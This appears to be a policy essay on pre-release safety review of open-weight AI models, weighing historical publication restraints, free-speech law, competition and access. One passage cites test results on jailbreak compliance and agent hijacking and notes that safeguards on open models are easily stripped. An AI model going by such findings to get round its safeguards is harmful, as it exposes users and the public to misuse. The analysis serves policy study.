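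The same record would help members notice releases that skipped review. A hash is a good way to recognise an approved model, because an honest developer has no reason to change the file, but a poor way to recognise a banned one. Hosting sites in member states could require an approved hash for any new model above a certain size. They could compare a derivative's weights with those of its approved parent and require the uploader to seek a new review only if the change was large.

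Review before release would not stop a developer from publishing on a site outside the treaty. Member countries could still download such a model, test it and keep it off their own markets if it failed. MacCarthy argues that the United States should require safety reviews of every model sold there, open or closed, because this would give China a reason to cooperate. The threat of exclusion from these markets would put more pressure on companies that publish weights to win foreign customers than on groups that don't need those customers.

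A body that could do part of this work has some international support. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU has backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Such a body could begin testing published open-weight models without American or Chinese help. To test models before release, it would need the developers' consent or a treaty that required them to cooperate.

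## Has review before publication worked, and what are the objections?

US officials have previously tried to review dangerous publications, including a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb, academic papers on cryptography and two papers on bird flu. The article and the bird flu papers appeared within a year, and the cryptography review rarely stopped anything. Reviewers of weights would have some of the same problems, but they could run the model and measure what it does, which is impossible with a text.

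### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 The Progressive, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. US law restricts nuclear weapon design data, whoever produces it, until the government declassifies it. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, officials offered to rewrite the article without the restricted data, and the magazine refused. The government sued, and in March federal judge Robert Warren barred the magazine from publishing the technical parts while the case continued.

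Warren gave his reasons in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, 1979). He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb also takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought it could speed up a medium-sized country's bomb programme by helping it avoid some dead ends. To the argument that other countries would get the bomb eventually, he answered that only five had it 26 years after the first American test, and that time can matter a great deal. He also reasoned that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to a nuclear war, which nobody could undo, whereas a later court could correct the damage to press freedom from wrongly stopping it.

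The injunction lasted about six months. While the magazine was appealing, a newspaper, the Press Connection, published a letter with similar information and the government dropped the case, as Mark and Scher recount in *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a study of how US courts might treat AI rules. The Progressive published Morland's article that November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry *United States v. Progressive Inc*.

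Warren's comparison fits weights well, because a developer can publish a withheld model later but can't take back a published one. The comparison depends on good evidence of the danger, though. Everyone in court knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, whereas the evidence that an open-weight model could help cause a catastrophe is much thinner. But a reviewer of weights can at least retrain the model and test it, while Warren had to decide between experts who flatly disagreed about the article, with no experiment that could settle their disagreement.

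The restraint failed because an outsider could work out similar facts from public sources. Nobody could reconstruct a frontier model's weights that way, but a rival developer with enough chips could publish an equally capable model. Open-weight developers have recently trailed the best closed ones by about six months, so an order against a single model might cause no more delay than Warren's injunction did.

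The government also argued that facts from public sources could become restricted once someone combined them in a revealing way. A similar rule for weights would let reviewers judge a strong derivative model by its own abilities, even if anyone could already download the models it came from.

### The cryptography papers

In the 1970s university researchers began publishing on cryptography, until then mostly a government subject. This worried the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. In 1977 an NSA employee warned an engineering society that papers at an upcoming conference might violate arms export rules. The following year the government imposed secrecy orders on two inventors' patent applications, then lifted them after protests.

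The agency's director, Bobby Inman, proposed talks, and the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a study group. Its February 1981 report recommended a trial of voluntary review. Authors would send the NSA their manuscripts before publication, and the agency would reply promptly and explain any objections as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could go to a five-member advisory committee, with two members chosen by the NSA and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals could still ignore the result. George Davida, a computer scientist who had received one of the secrecy orders, dissented from the report.

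The NSA objected to few papers, and academic cryptography grew quickly. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the review prevented any harm, because they seldom hear about papers that were quietly withdrawn. In one publicly known failure, the NSA asked Xerox in 1989 not to publish a paper on new ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle. Xerox agreed, but someone who already had a copy gave it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

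The NSA's review of academic papers is probably the closest precedent for the current American review of AI models, which is also voluntary. Academic authors lost little by waiting a few weeks for the NSA's comments, so cooperation was easy. A company that is counting on an open release to win customers has more reason to refuse. Removing one ability from a finished model is also harder than deleting a paragraph from a paper to satisfy the agency.

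The reviewer may also have a conflict of interest. An agency that breaks codes has a reason to keep strong ones out of public use, even if the public would benefit from them, and may want sole use of a model that finds software flaws. The NSA is such an agency, and under the June 2026 order its director decides which models qualify for review.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 has killed about half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. The US government had helped fund the work, and it asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to examine both papers before Science and Nature published them.

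In December the board recommended that the journals publish the general findings without the methods and exact mutations. It could not enforce this, but both journals held the papers back. The plan required giving the full details privately to scientists and health officials who needed them, but nobody had a system for deciding who qualified. Experts who met at the World Health Organization in February 2012 concluded that such a system could not be set up quickly, and favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay.

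At the end of March the board considered revised versions and changed its mind. It voted unanimously to release Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to release Fouchier's. Members had heard more about how the findings could help health officials recognise dangerous strains, and had learned that Fouchier's virus did not kill ferrets that caught it through the air. Both papers were in print by the end of June. Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, complained that the government had arranged the March meeting to produce that result.

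The Dutch government's own review had legal force. The government insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his revised paper to Science in the United States. He applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. His employer, Erasmus Medical Center, challenged the requirement, relying on the exemptions for basic research and for information in the public domain. A district court rejected both arguments in 2013, finding that the work had a practical aim and that the paper contained new information. In 2015 an appeal court set that ruling aside without deciding whether Fouchier had needed a licence, because he already had one.

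The district court read the public-domain exemption as covering only what was already public. That reading would suit a treaty that requires approval for a first release, but the appeal leaves it with little authority.

The American board's experience is more useful for designing a review. The board saw the papers only after the experiments were over and Fouchier had described his results at a conference. A developer that announces a large training run in advance gives reviewers more time. The board also had no fixed standard for how dangerous a paper had to be to be restricted, which probably made it easier for a new set of speakers to change the outcome. Its plan for private sharing failed because there was no system for it, though someone could have built one beforehand. Any scheme of verified downloads for researchers would need such a system before the first restricted model arrived.

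### What supporters of limits want

Anthropic has become the best-known company in favor of limits on open-weight models, but it doesn't want to ban them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained this position in a post Anthropic published in July 2026, after reports that US officials might stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also argued that banning American businesses from using open models would do nothing to stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

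Amodei asks for three other measures: tighter controls on chips for China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He thinks the tests would have to be global to work, and that China might agree to them at least for biological weapons, since it would also suffer from an attack.

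Critics accused Anthropic of protecting its business of selling access to closed models. The company would have to put its own models through the same tests, but open developers would probably bear more of the burden because open weights need stricter tests. That conflict of interest is a reason to have someone other than a competitor set the tests, but it doesn't make the underlying concern wrong. Justin Cappos, who has no closed model to sell, told CBS News that the safeguards on an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless".

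Mark and Scher would go further than Amodei. They want companies to release frontier models, whether as weights or as a hosted service, only when the government can assure the public that the models are safe. They compare this with the approval of aircraft and medicines.

### Is a licence to publish weights censorship?

Requiring a licence to publish is a prior restraint, which American courts distrust because it lets an official suppress something before anyone has seen it. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that what AI systems produce should be protected because people have a right to receive ideas from any source, and because developers exercise editorial control when they choose training data and decide how a model should behave. An opponent of licensing could extend this argument to weights, since they result from those choices and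 withholding them would deprive the public of every text that people could have produced with them.

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* answers that a safety law restricts weights because of what they can do, regardless of what they may express, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions even on source code. Mark and Scher add that weights are instructions to a machine, and that engineers don't discuss trillions of parameters one by one. They compare weights to compiled code and say the appeal judges in Daniel Bernstein's encryption case declined to protect compiled code, but the judges left that question undecided. The comparison is sensible, but no binding decision supports it. A summary of the study, Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, calls the analysis a starting point.

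Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, also considers it an open question whether weights are speech, and concludes that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. This is good advice for a treaty's drafters, because if they assumed that weights were not speech and the US Supreme Court later disagreed, American participation could collapse after other countries had written rules that depended on it.

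Which protections a court would demand depends on how it classified the rule. The table follows Mark and Scher's account of the main possibilities.

| Type of rule | What the government would need |
|---|---|
| Order that forbids a particular publication | Proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm |
| Licensing system for speech | Clear standards, quick decisions, access to a court, and the burden of justifying a refusal |
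| Restriction based on content | A compelling interest and a rule that restricts little more than necessary |
| Restriction that ignores content | An important interest and a rule substantially related to it |

A review of weights could fall into more than one row. A test of whether a model can break into a simulated network measures what the model does, so a court might regard the test as unrelated to content. Tests for biological weapons mostly examine what the model writes, so they look more like a restriction on content. The government could therefore face a stricter legal test in biology, where a mistake might kill far more people. Mark and Scher think the government could still win, citing a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent.

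A licensing system's requirements for clear standards and quick decisions would change the design of a review. Clear standards would rule out a secret trigger, such as the classified benchmark in the current American framework, but a treaty body could publish the limits and keep only the test questions secret. The need for quick decisions counts against a rule that refuses every model the reviewers haven't reached by the deadline.

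The burden of proof is harder to reconcile, because a safety case requires the developer to show that its model is safe, while the legal safeguard requires the government to justify a refusal. A system could combine them by making the developer supply the evidence and letting it publish unless officials can defend their refusal before a judge. That would weaken the review when test results are ambiguous.

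Without formal rules, however, governments may intervene informally. In spring 2026 the White House told Anthropic not to give more companies access to its Mythos model, and Anthropic complied although the legal basis was unclear. *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, a post by the blogger thezvi, relays the policy analyst Neil Chilson's objection that such arbitrary decisions favour well-connected companies and can be worse than formal regulation. Under a licensing law, a developer would at least have a deadline and a court to appeal to.

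### Would review protect the largest companies?

The industry letter of July 2026 makes the economic case against restrictions. The number of signatories grew quickly. The State of AI reported 25 companies on 24 July, the day the letter was published, and PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* reported 77 organisations three days later. A later copy of the letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists roughly 270. Google and OpenAI signed after the launch, which left Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

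The signatories argue that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own. A customer can pick a cheap model for routine work and keep its data and improvements when switching suppliers. Several companies can host the same model, so they compete on price. Many signatories profit from open weights because they sell chips or hosting, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI and Google signed, since both sell closed models.

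One objection to review is that only large companies can afford it. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that rules which penalise open-weight models would favour closed ones, and that a market with a few closed providers could lead to regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them. The Cato Institute considers such rules a greater risk to innovation and liberty than the models themselves.

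A high threshold for review would protect most small developers, because training a model above it already costs far more than testing one. The threshold would not help a small company that improves a published model. A fair system could offer such companies free testing, funded by a fee on large training runs. Refusals to allow publication would still favour companies that sell hosted access. Amodei accepts that open weights strengthen competition for at least some uses.

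The Manhattan Institute proposes giving American laboratories antitrust protection in exchange for scheduled, tested open releases. This would make testing part of a bargain that produces more open models. The laboratories already want the protection so that they can work together against distillation and other threats. The institute argues that businesses hesitate to build on American open models partly because new ones are released at unpredictable times.

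This gives developers a reason to welcome a review, which most other proposals don't. But a fixed schedule would pressure evaluators to pass a doubtful model in time, so they would need the right to postpone a release. A laboratory might also decide that the legal protection was worth less than keeping its best models closed. The offer has no value to a Chinese developer that doesn't fear American antitrust law, so a treaty would have to offer it something else, such as access to members' markets.

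### Do open weights help defenders more than attackers?

The signatories argue that defenders need tools as good as the attackers'. They also argue, in Microsoft's copy of the letter, that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. With an open model, many researchers can look for problems independently.

The best example of open weights helping defenders is Hugging Face's use of an open Chinese model to investigate the July 2026 attack. Brookings quotes the company's explanation that the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable "treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one".

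This shows that defenders need models that will examine an attack, but not that everyone else needs the same weights. A closed developer could check that a customer is a security team and relax the safeguards for it. But the customer would depend on the developer, and perhaps on the developer's government. When the White House stopped Anthropic from extending access to Mythos, European companies were among those that wanted access. The defence argument against a treaty limiting open releases would be weaker if the treaty also gave members' hospitals, utilities and security teams a right to use the best closed models for protection.

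Amodei disputes the claim that wide access necessarily favours defenders. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. Woodward and Rogoyski value open models as insurance against losing access to closed ones, but recognise that adversaries can use the open ones too.

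The defence argument is fairly strong for cyber skills, except where old equipment is slow to repair, and much weaker for biology. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers within days, so a model that finds flaws can help defenders a great deal, especially if they get it first. Immunising a population takes longer.

### Countries and universities that can't train their own

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which warns that communities in poorer regions could miss out on AI's benefits without open weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2024 count in which only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions (groups of data centres that cloud companies rent out), and only 30 had regions with the chips AI needs. The United States and China had 49 such regions between them, and the rest of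 the world had 52.

Cheap hosted access solves only part of this. A country that uses a foreign service must send its data abroad, and the supplier can withdraw the service, as foreign users of Anthropic's models found in June 2026. With the weights, a ministry or university can adapt a model to local languages and laws and keep running it whatever happens to the supplier. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), which studied an online forum of people who run models themselves, found that users value this control over their data and computing. It recommends rules that account for how people deploy a model, and warns against restrictions that would end local use without meaningfully reducing risk.

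For now, a review with a high threshold would take little away from most of these users. A university with ordinary servers can't run a model of Kimi K3's size, and the smaller models it can run would mostly pass or be exempt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly suggests that the benefits of openness may outweigh the risks for models too weak to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will accept.

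This reply will become less convincing as small models improve. If a model that fits on a university server one day has dangerous skills, a treaty could protect the public only by withholding a model that poorer countries could actually use. Those countries would also object if American and Chinese officials alone set the tests. They would have more reason to accept refusals if they had seats on the reviewing body and guaranteed access to the refused models on secure servers, preferably in several countries.

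*The Open-Weight Paradox* instead proposes letting the weights spread and putting the controls in the chips. A chip would produce a signed record of the work it did, and would limit how much computing it gave to work without such a record. Governments could then keep weights available and still notice, for example, a large retraining run. But existing chips can't do this, and small models will run on old hardware for years. Removing a model's safeguards also takes so little computing that a limit on large jobs wouldn't stop it. Many people would also object to a computer that reports on its owner.

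### Would users just move to other models?

Restrictions in one country may send users to models from another. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that limiting American open releases would probably not slow China's progress, and would lead governments, universities and startups around the world to build on Chinese models instead. China would then earn the commercial returns and gain influence over technical standards.

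The move could also make users less safe. The Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 test by CAISI in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used common jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models tested. Programs that act for a user were on average 12 times as likely to be hijacked if they ran on DeepSeek's models. These weaknesses matter most to ordinary users and businesses, since a determined attacker can strip the safeguards from any open model, whichever country it comes from.

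A second kind of displacement is towards unsupervised use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* predicts that people who lose legal access will turn to informal copies and to providers in places with weaker rules. It cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organisation had prohibited. The survey is good evidence that employees evade workplace bans, but weaker evidence that people would evade limits on weights, because running a large unapproved model takes much more money and skill than opening a forbidden website.

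Displacement is a strong objection to limits in the United States alone, because officials can stop American releases but leave equally good Chinese ones available. The objection is weaker against a treaty that both countries join. The Manhattan Institute reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of open-weight downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, and American models for 36.5%. The treaty would therefore cover the developers behind more than three-quarters of those downloads. Most of the rest presumably came from developers in other countries, such as Mistral in France. Users who were refused a Chinese or American model could switch to models from those developers unless the developers' governments also joined.
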